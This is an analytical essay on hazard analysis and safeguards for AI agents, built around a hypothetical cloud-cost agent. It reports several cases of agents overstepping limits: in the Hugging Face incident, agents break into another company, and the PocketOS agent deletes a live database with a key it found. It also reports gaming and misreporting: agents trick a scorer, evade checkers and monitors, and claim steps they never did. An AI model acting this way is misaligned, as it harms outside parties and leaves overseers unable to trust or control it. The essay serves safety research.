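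Carlucci and colleagues used their second method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to look for gaps in what AI companies and regulators have published about how developers control their models. They checked whether each control loop had somebody who gives a command, something that receives it, and feedback, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents describe an executive who can approve a model for temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but nobody with the matching power to restrict its use. Someone inside the companies may have that power, since the analysis covered only published documents. Analysts can find this kind of omission without imagining any particular accident, because they compare each loop with a template.

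The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), deals with accidents in which everybody does their job more or less normally. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as writing code or reviewing it, and asks what happens when several of them vary in unhelpful ways at once. The team found four patterns:

- Safeguards loosen together. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and reviewers get more code to check in the same time.
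- The company upgrades the model overnight, but its monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of examining the code independently.

None of these requires an agent that schemes or even searches hard. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and Carlucci and colleagues note that this assumption fails if an agent adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. The assumption can also fail without hostility, as when the cloud-bill agent looks for a way around a refused command. FRAM users also normally assume that technology's behaviour varies much less than people's, but the team had to drop that assumption for the agent.

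FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but the team had only documents. They haven't confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns they identified occurs in a real company, and they didn't rank them because they had no data on frequency or severity. A developer with access to its own records would have to confirm and rank them.

### Prompts and categories

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts for the last step of STPA, meant to make the analyst's search more thorough. The researchers took a simple control loop, in which a person oversees a system containing an AI, and asked how the AI could make each part go wrong. The overseer may react too slowly, underestimate the AI's abilities, or be unwilling to switch it off because the business depends on it. The AI may ignore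 a command because it has the wrong goal, or because it understands the intended goal better than the overseer does and sees that obeying would be dangerous.

Those last two cases need different remedies, but an overseer who sees only that the AI disobeyed can't tell which one occurred. An analyst working without prompts might easily have listed only the first.

Barrett and colleagues tried their table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the table straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied. This shows that the table can generate ideas, but an invented case has no real accidents to check the table against for omissions. They didn't compare the table with other methods, and they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee finding every hazard. They also left out interactions between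 AI agents. In support of their approach, they cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the position that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. Their method has assessors work through aspects of the AI system, which fall into four categories. For the cloud-bill agent, they might look like this:

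| Category | Meaning | Example for the cloud-bill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Planning a series of steps to reduce spending |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about particular fields | How cloud suppliers store data and close accounts |
| Affordances | What its surroundings let it do | A command line, a browser and an email account |
| Impact domains | Where the effects fall | Customers whose records the company holds |

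Assessors take one aspect at a time and imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system. They hold everything else fixed and ask what harm becomes possible. For example, they might ask what the agent could do if its login gave it full control of the storage account. This can reveal a dangerous combination even if nobody has thought of a particular command.

For each aspect, assessors look for both incompetence-based hazards, where the system fails at something people want (the agent mistypes a command), and competence-based hazards, where it succeeds at something they don't want (the agent lowers the bill by deleting the backups). An FMEA team asks mainly about the first kind. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the second kind to cause the larger harms and consider it harder to predict, because testers can't simply check whether the system has met its specification.

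The categories branch into five levels, from "capabilities" at the top to individual hazards at the bottom. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for comprehensive coverage in the top three levels. The entries in the lower two are examples, and assessors must add others that apply to their own system. STPA likewise has headings that cover everything and entries that somebody has to think of.

The method also produces rough probabilities. Assessors break a scenario into steps and multiply:

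P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the cloud-bill agent can delete the backups, a 10% chance that it does so if it can, and a 2% chance that deleting them causes a permanent loss. The chance of a permanent loss from deletion is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. Assessors record such results in broad bands because data on new kinds of accident are too scarce for exact figures.

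The summary then shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that averaging doesn't hide a severe risk. But it doesn't show how risk adds up across scenarios. If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 100, yet the summary scores all ten the same as a single scenario. A separate chart counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the difference. Neither the summary nor the chart includes scenarios that the assessors missed.

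Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully deal with unknown risks and that the examples may anchor assessors on familiar hazards. In 2025 the tool was an early version, still in its first user tests. Experts who reviewed it liked its structure, but the paper gives no evidence of how many real hazards assessors find with it.

### How much of the risk do the lists cover?

Twenty-two experts discussed this question at a workshop, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results. It argues that engineers can clearly specify and bound the failure modes of nuclear plants and aircraft, but not those of the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended environments.

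The physicists who reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* thought a complete set of accident sequences was conceptually impossible even for a reactor, so the contrast between reactors and AI agents is less sharp than it may appear. But nuclear engineers had two advantages over an analyst of AI agents. They knew that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, which limited what they had to search for, and they had hundreds of reactor-years of operation that might have revealed a major omission.

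The workshop's more cautious conclusion is that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. If the scenarios on a list add up to a 1% chance of disaster a year, scenarios missing from the list can only raise the total. The 1% is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. A lower bound can help a company decide which of two known dangers to fix first, but showing that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound.

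The experts also knew of no objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough. Forecasters can check a flood model against records of floods, but the catastrophes in these AI risk models haven't happened, and Jackson and colleagues found that near misses were poorly documented. They suggest building several models with different assumptions and having more confidence where the results agree. This would help with errors in the estimates but less with omissions, because models that all leave out the same scenario can still produce the same results.

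The workshop dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, so its conclusions apply to office agents only by analogy. It also recorded expert opinion rather than measurements. The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks because they share authors. Sean Fillingham co-wrote the workshop paper and the studies by Carlucci and colleagues and by Barrett and colleagues. Anna Katariina Wisakanto also co-wrote the workshop paper.

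Safety engineers at the University of York have pointed out that AI developers haven't even settled which hazards to list. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examined safety cases for advanced AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. One influential proposal concentrates on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, while another covers a broader range of dangers. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides.

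The deletion at PocketOS would fall far below that threshold. But the same condition, an agent with access to a key it shouldn't have, could cause a small loss at one company and an enormous one at another. A developer who lists only conditions that seem likely to end in catastrophe may therefore miss some that first appear in minor accidents.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise developers for making most of their safety argument just before they release a model. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They want developers to identify hazards from the start and keep a log of them for as long as the system exists.

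Their own example shows how hard it is to argue that a list of hazards is complete. It supports the claim that an AI system will not have a catastrophic impact by examining two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Two dangers are enough for an illustration, but in a real safety case, dealing perfectly with both would not establish the claim. The developer would also need a separate argument that the list is complete, like the one the FDA asks of pump makers.

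### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the program that marks the answers into accepting cheats. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish summary of METR's report, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that 700 agents joined the attack.

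The means were open-ended in this case, since the agents had a test to pass and chose how to go about it. The entries below fit the case best and help show whether any of the methods would have warned of it. They include entries from two lists of agent failures published in 2025, Microsoft's taxonomy and the list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

| Method or list | Entry that fits | What it leaves out |
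|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The isolation of the sandboxes fails | Agents that search for a gap and share what they find |
| FMEA | A sandbox lets messages through; the scorer accepts a false answer | An attack on another company |
| STPA, as in the coding-agent study | The agent runs commands beyond its task; the agent influences the tests that people use to judge it | Cooperation between agents |
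| Microsoft's taxonomy | Insufficient isolation | Why the agents would attack anyone |
| OWASP's list | Rogue agents | What the agents would do |

A fault-tree analyst would first have had to choose the right top event. For a team running a test, "the scores are wrong" comes to mind more easily than "our agents break into another company". Even with the right event, the probabilities would have been misleading. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox by itself. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds a gap is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰), but on average only 1.2 would. Once agents can exchange messages, hundreds may be able to use a gap that one of them finds. The analyst could include this as a common cause, but only after thinking of a message board that wasn't supposed to exist.

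A competent FMEA team might well have written both rows in the table. A sandbox is meant to keep agents apart and a scorer is meant to reject false answers, and each row records a failure to do so. But if the team considered one failure at a time, as FMEA teams usually do, it would list inflated scores as the effect in both rows, and neither row would lead to Hugging Face.

STPA does better, and Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis the month before the break-in, so they can't have fitted it to the event. Their seventh hazard, an agent that influences the tests people use to judge it, closely matches the attempts to trick the scorer. But they were analysing an agent that writes code for engineers, and their control structure contains only one agent. Hugging Face is also outside their system, so an attack on it would count only if it damaged the developer, for example its reputation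 or legal standing.

Cooperation between agents was a known danger. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used to build their fictional company, developers had already acknowledged that models might find unmonitored channels and use other agents to get around restrictions. Wisakanto and colleagues had named harmful coordination between AI systems as a type of hazard in 2025. Barrett and colleagues also knew of it but excluded it to keep their analysis simple. So at least part of the problem had been described in writing before July.

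The published lists are less helpful than their titles suggest, because many of their entries come from computer security and concern attacks on agents. Wisakanto and colleagues cite Microsoft's taxonomy for dangers such as agent compromise and memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information in an agent's stored notes. OWASP's entry on insecure communication between agents is mainly about protecting messages that agents are supposed to exchange. At Hugging Face, the agents were the attackers, and they weren't supposed to exchange messages at all. The entry "Rogue agents" does cover what happened, but it is so broad that it would cover almost anything an agent did against its developers' wishes.

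### How far does hindsight flatter the lists?

A matching entry is easy to find once the event is known, especially in a long list. Suppose each of the 35 types of scenario in the coding-agent study has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of seeming to fit an incident picked at random. The chance that at least one seems to fit is then 1 − 0.9³⁵, or 97.5%. The 10% is made up, but the calculation shows why a match proves little by itself. A better test is whether the entry would have led somebody to install a safeguard that stopped the agents. "Rogue agents" probably would not have, but "The scorer accepts a false answer" might have, because an engineer can test a scorer with false answers.

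The best match also depends on which account of the event one uses. The Decoder initially reported, based on OpenAI's statement, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, which would match an entry about theft of confidential data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators later concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked, which better matches the hazard about influencing tests. If people can disagree about the right entry after an investigation, choosing which entries deserved attention beforehand would have been much harder.

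In the FAA's evaluation of STPA, the analysts didn't know about the in-service events that their results would later be compared with. None of the studies of AI systems described here includes a test like that. Researchers could run one by giving analysts a description of OpenAI's test as it stood at the start of July, asking them for hazards and safeguards, and having other people judge which safeguards would have stopped the agents. They would need analysts who hadn't read the news, and many more incidents than this one. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies.

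## Can safety rest on limiting outcomes or actions instead?

A company can't list every way an office agent might cut its cloud bill. But it can list the few results it refuses to accept, or the few actions the agent may take. It can also limit the damage from any action, or prove that some part of the system behaves properly whatever the agent does. All of these guard against at least some methods nobody has thought of, but they cost money or make the agent less useful, and most need a complete list of something else.

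### Forbidding an outcome

Suppose the company adopts the rule "customer data must always be recoverable". Like the constraints that STPA analysts derive from hazards, this rule applies however the agent does its task, so nobody has to revise it when the agent gets a new tool.

Rueß and Burton (2022) write this kind of rule as a formula in *Safe AI*. In their example, EB is a car's automatic emergency brake and S is a set of states known to be safe. The brake is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that whenever it acts in a state in S, it leaves the car in a state in S. For the cloud-bill agent, S could contain every state with at least two working copies of the data. The formula works only if engineers can identify S, which is harder than it looks.

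Limiting outcomes is difficult partly because the company needs a complete list of bad ones, just as STPA needs a complete list of losses. A rule against destroying data doesn't prevent leaks, so the company also needs a rule about confidentiality, probably another about spending, and so on.

The company must also state each rule precisely. It has to decide how old a backup may be, since yesterday's doesn't contain this morning's orders, and how long a restore may take. It also can't write "always" into the rule, because some customers have a legal right to have their data erased.

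Vaguer rules are worse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. For example, if the company measures recoverability by counting copies, an agent can save money by putting both copies on the same cheap disk, where a single failure could destroy both.

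Language models can help write formal rules, with mixed results. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but somebody still has to check their translations.

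Finally, the company needs a way to enforce the rule. A monthly test restore would reveal the loss only after the data are gone, so a program has to judge each action before it happens. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports a test of such a checker on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out transactions for users under written policies. According to Dantas and colleagues, the checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. With checking, the models also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

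A 94% success rate offers less protection if an agent keeps trying. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting past the checker, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. The experiment covered only two open-weight models, and Dantas and colleagues say that other researchers need to replicate it. More capable agents might finish more tasks safely, or find more ways around the checker.

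Judging actions one at a time also misses dangers that depend on their order. Deleting an old storage volume, for example, is reckless until staff have tested the new copy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates monitors that compare an agent's whole history with formal rules, using recordings that include 36,700 runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. It concludes that such monitors need trustworthy records of where the agent's information came from. They can also raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which cites the study, notes that generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, an office agent that did 200 harmless jobs a month would set off about 59 false alarms, and staff would probably start to ignore them.

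### A fixed menu of actions

The company could instead take away the command line, the browser and the email account, and give the agent four buttons:

- switch off a test server that nobody has used for 30 days
- move log files older than a year to cheaper storage
- make a server smaller, within set limits
- send the manager a savings report in a fixed format

Hazard analysis works again because an analyst can go through the four actions with STPA's tables, as Thomas did for the train doors. A computer can also check combinations, since ten steps chosen from four actions give 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, whereas a command of 100 typed characters has about 10¹⁹⁸ possible forms. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that engineers can check deterministic agents by examining every pair of state and action.

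The drawback is that the agent can make only the savings its designers thought of. If it notices that two departments pay for the same monitoring service, it can't cancel one contract, or mention the duplication unless the report has a field for it. With only these four buttons, an ordinary script that switches off idle servers might do nearly as well as a language model. The company pays for the model mainly because it can find savings that nobody listed, and the menu removes most of that advantage.

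Designers will therefore be tempted to add something more flexible. A button for running a script restores everything the agent could do from a command line, limited only by the permissions of the account that runs the script. The risk of a button for sending free text is less obvious. The agent can ask readers to do anything they have permission to do, so an analyst has to consider their permissions as well as the agent's. A message template with blanks for a server's name and an amount of money is much safer, provided the blanks accept only names and amounts.

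The labels on the buttons also have to be accurate. Bellay and colleagues give the example of a tool called "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. They recommend restricted languages for one field of work. An agent can express only certain kinds of request in such a language, and another program can check each one. This lets the agent do more than it could with four buttons, while ruling out most of what it could type at a command line. But somebody has to design the language and extend it whenever the agent needs to make a new kind of request.

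### Capping the damage

A company that can't predict how the agent will pursue its goal can still limit the harm that results. For example, it could keep a third copy of its data with a different supplier, give the agent no login for it, and pay for it from a budget the agent isn't trying to cut.

A pessimistic assumption is that the agent destroys every copy it can reach once in 20 years. The company then loses its data only if the third copy is unusable at the time. By the earlier figures for backups, the chance of this is 5% if staff test a restore once a year and about 0.4% if they test monthly. The yearly probability of a permanent loss from this cause is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 with yearly tests, or 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002 with monthly ones. These figures don't depend on how the agent destroys the other copies, so they still hold if it discovers a new route or switches routes when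 one is blocked, unless one of those routes leads to the third copy.

The third copy protects the data only if it is actually out of the agent's reach. The coding agent at PocketOS wasn't supposed to have access to the live database either. If one employee can delete the third copy alone and also reads the agent's emails, the agent could get it deleted through that employee, so the company should require two people to approve the deletion. The copy also costs money, which works against the aim of spending less, and gives thieves one more place to steal the data from.

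Making actions reversible is a cheaper limit. The storage system can treat a deletion as a request and keep the files for another 30 days, which means paying to store them for an extra month. At PocketOS, a delay like this would have given staff time to cancel the deletion. But nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it, or make leaked data secret again.

Spending limits are easy to set and protect against many kinds of mistake. The agent with the oversized database ran up $2,400 in six months, and a limit of $100 a month would have kept that to $600. However, a limit should block only new purchases, because one that also stops the company from paying existing bills could cause the supplier to close an account and delete the data in it.

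A limit on each action may do little to limit the total effect. An agent that can delete at most 1% of the remaining files each day could still remove 63% of them in 100 days. A company using such an agent also needs a cumulative limit, and a supplier whose agents work for a thousand companies may need one that covers all of those companies together.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest time limits. An agent's permission to act could expire after a fixed period, and the system would move to a safe mode unless somebody verified it again. They warn that switching off a system, such as the controller of a moving car, isn't always safe, so a trustworthy backup may need to take over. The cloud-bill agent has a milder version of this problem. If it stops halfway through moving data, there may be only one complete copy, so a sensible safe mode would finish the copying and delete nothing.

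### Proving a property for every input

Testers learn about the cases they try. With a proof, engineers can cover every case, including those nobody has imagined, by reasoning from something all the cases share.

Suppose the agent can delete copies of the data only through a tool that counts the working copies and blocks the deletion if just two are left. Let *n* be the number of working copies, and suppose it starts at 2 or more. Each use of the tool either leaves *n* unchanged or, if *n* is at least 3, lowers it by one, so *n* is still at least 2 afterwards. The same reasoning applies to every later use, so *n* is at least 2 after any number of uses, whatever the agent is trying to do.

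The proof is correct, but it assumes that only the tool changes *n*, that every copy counted as working can be restored, and that the tool handles one request at a time. In practice, *n* also changes when disks fail or suppliers close accounts. And if two agents use the tool at the same moment when there are three copies, each request may find three copies and delete one, leaving a single copy. Engineers can easily fix this second problem, but only if they notice the assumption.

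Until recently, few projects had the resources for proofs about real software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification start-up Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team took 239 of these test programs and turned each test's expected outcome into a mathematical property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs found along the way.

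The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

The guarantee holds for a modeled environment in which each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, under Linux on a RISC-V processor. It doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries, so a program could pass while giving a wrong answer if it didn't crash and no internal check caught the error. Most computers use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

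Bugs can survive in the parts that a proof leaves out. In a test quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs of formally verified code turned up no memory errors in the application itself, but revealed two bugs elsewhere. One could have let attackers make the program unavailable, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was a memory error in the supporting software that the proofs assumed was correct.

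Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to prove and about which model of the system. They work for a verification vendor, but their examples are persuasive. In one, a language model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The language model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A rule for the company's data, such as "every copy marked as tested can be restored", could fail in the same way, because it is true if nobody marks a copy as tested.

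### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees like these for AI systems that act in the world, and call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the system's outputs change its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Engineers don't need to understand how the AI reaches its decisions, because they can apply the verifier to its outputs.

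For the cloud-bill agent, the world model would have to include the storage system, the supplier's rules and the colleagues who read the agent's emails. Nobody can accurately predict what a colleague will do. Dalrymple et al. suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. If a colleague has permission to delete every copy, a cautious set includes that possibility, and the guarantee can't be proved until the company changes the colleague's permissions. The company should probably change them anyway, and the failed proof would help it discover the problem.

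The proposal's definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Engineers therefore need a complete account of how the relevant parts of the world work, instead of a complete list of the agent's means. They can make the model pessimistic, but the verifier will then also reject many harmless actions.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this minimum is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. An agent that types hundreds of commands a day would need a far better model, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure ε for an action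 like emailing a colleague.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be true of the most extreme scenarios, but the agent at PocketOS needed no elaborate plan to delete a database. An AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that people can't inspect. Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. That is an advantage over an informal argument, although a reviewer may find it as hard to notice a missing assumption as a missing hazard.

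Of the three components, the verifier has advanced the most since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and they hoped AI would take over much of it. The Anthropic project shows that AI can now do this, at least for crashes and memory errors. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that people have moved from asking how to prove things to asking what they can prove. The other two components are further behind. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and predicts that it will secure many vulnerable components without eliminating all risks.

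Dalrymple and colleagues think narrow guarantees are worth having even if the full proposal fails. One of their examples is a guarantee that nobody can log in to a machine without the correct credentials. That guarantee would stop many attackers, but it wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because the agent had found a working key.

### Safe systems from unsafe agents

Bellay and colleagues assume that agents, like people, will make mistakes. They distinguish two ways of dealing with human error. Under the person approach, an organisation blames whoever made the mistake and responds with training or discipline. Under the system approach, it treats some errors as inevitable and designs the surroundings to make them rarer and less damaging. Retraining a language model to behave better corresponds to the person approach. They don't reject it, but they want engineers to give more attention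 to the connections between the agent and the rest of the system.

One approach looks for equivalents in agents of twelve common causes of human error, known in aviation as the "dirty dozen". The equivalent of fatigue is having more text than the model can handle, so that it loses track of safety instructions. Pressure also has an equivalent, as an agent may report completing all five steps of a task after carrying out only two. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's own report that backups are intact.

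Pausing the nightly backup, keeping old copies for a shorter time and deleting a duplicate volume may each be harmless, but together they could leave the company with a single copy of its data. Bellay and colleagues also suggest that agents work out the combined consequences of their actions before carrying them out, and that separate "critic" agents look for dangerous combinations. This could catch plans that a check on single actions would miss. But a critic built on the same model as the agent may miss the same dangers, while a copy that the agent can't reach protects the data even if every model makes the same mistake.

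Combining several safeguards makes sense because they fail in different places, as the three routes to losing the customer data show.

| Safeguard | Agent deletes the backups | Supplier closes an account | Colleague moves files to a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks commands for data loss | Blocks most attempts | Misses a request sent by email | Misses it |
| The four-button menu | Prevents it | Prevents the agent from asking | Prevents the agent from asking |
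| Third copy with another supplier | Data survive | Data survive | Data survive, but a thief can read the laptop |
| Deletion tool with a proof | Prevents it, if the agent has no other way to delete | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The menu has the best results in this table but loses the most savings. If a company wants the agent to keep its general tools, the third copy is the best single protection against permanent loss, though the company also needs a separate safeguard against leaks.

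Bellay and colleagues' paper is a short proposal without experiments, so it can't show how much safer such a system would be. They also acknowledge that the comparison with people is weakened because agents' internal workings are often less stable than people's. Small changes in wording can produce large changes in what an agent does. Engineers can design around known human errors because next year's pilots will probably make much the same ones. But a company that replaces its agent's model may get different errors, so it would have to test the critic agents and the command checker again, though the third copy would work as before.

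## Can the list keep up if it is extended during use?

A company could also accept that its hazard list is incomplete, deploy the agent, and add new hazards as they turn up. Carmakers already do this with automated driving. For agents, this works only if people can find new hazards faster than the agents' behaviour changes.

### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

A car can cause an accident even when all its parts work, for example if its software mistakes a pedestrian in a costume for a bush. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind, while ISO 26262 covers faults in the electronics. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether the scenarios are known to them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them.

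| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers check that these stay safe | Engineers change the car, or restrict where it may drive itself |
| Unknown | These do no harm | Engineers search for these and estimate the remaining risk |

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is original in dealing explicitly with scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. The aim is to make their contribution to the risk acceptably small.

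Engineers start by identifying hazards and deciding how much remaining risk they will accept. They then look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that bring out a weakness in the car. STPA is one method the standard suggests for this. Engineers can assess the known dangers one at a time. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they need statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown dangers is low enough. They also have to keep monitoring the cars after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk was right.

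The PocketOS deletion shows how a scenario could move through the table. Before April 2026, few people would have listed "an agent solves a login problem with a key from an unrelated file". It is now a known, unsafe scenario, and a company can make it safe by keeping such keys where agents can't read them.

This process can be very slow. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many rare triggering conditions, finding enough of them may be unaffordable. Suppose a car does something dangerous once every 1,000 hours. If ten conditions cause this, each arising once in 10,000 hours, engineers who fix each one after its first appearance will halve the risk in about 7,000 hours. If 1,000 conditions cause it, each arising once in a million hours, halving the risk takes about 700,000 hours. In both cases, the first dangerous event comes after about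 1,000 hours, so the engineers can't tell at first which case they face.

### Estimating what is missing

People maintaining the list can tell later how complete it is by counting repeats. The list is nearly complete for practical purposes if most new incidents resemble earlier ones, and far from complete if most do not. Alan Turing turned this idea into a formula while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *STADS* (2018) applied the formula to software testing to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal something new.

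Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents with its agents and sorted them into kinds, 30 of which have occurred only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

kinds seen once ÷ all incidents = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

Of the 200 incidents, 30 are the only ones of their kind. If one of the 200 were picked at random, someone who had seen only the other 199 would therefore have a 15% chance of finding it to be of a new kind. The next incident should be of a new kind about as often.

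If a kind of incident has probability p, the chance that it occurs exactly once in n incidents is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that an incident is of a kind absent from n − 1 others. The analyst doesn't need to know p for any kind, or how many kinds exist.

The physicists who reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* wanted analysts to show that they had left out only small contributions to risk. The Good-Turing estimate helps because it gives a probability to hazards that nobody has named, but it doesn't measure how bad they are. It counts a deleted test file and a lost customer database equally, and the first catastrophe may belong to the 15%.

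The result also depends on how finely people divide incidents into kinds. Few incidents will look new if "an agent deletes data" is one kind, but nearly all will if the kind includes the tool, the file and the reason. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The data contained 14 kinds when divided only by activity, such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Each time, more of the wearer's behaviour fell into kinds with little data. With still finer categories, kinds seen fewer than five times made up about 95% of the total. A company can therefore get a reassuring estimate by using broad categories, so it should fix the categories before it counts.

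Some incidents also contain several new things at once. At Hugging Face, for instance, agents set up a message board, tricked a scorer and broke into another company. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the same problem in software testing, where one test can reach hundreds of new parts of a program. In its invented example, the number of parts reached only once jumps from 4 to 1,021 at the hundredth test, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 1,021%. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reached at least one such part. There are three, which gives 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was about a fifth of the usual formula's.

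### When the source of incidents changes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that incidents are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Traffic changes slowly enough for this to be a reasonable approximation, at least for a while. There are several reasons to doubt that the assumption holds for agents.

Fixing one kind of incident can raise the share of later incidents that are new. Suppose 100 of the 200 incidents were of one kind, and engineers prevented that kind from recurring. If nothing else changes, the company will have half as many incidents, but the chance that any one of them is of a new kind will rise from 15% to 30%. This is easy to allow for, because new kinds appear no faster than before. It is harder to allow for an agent that looks for another route when engineers block the first, because the fix can then lead to new kinds of incidents.

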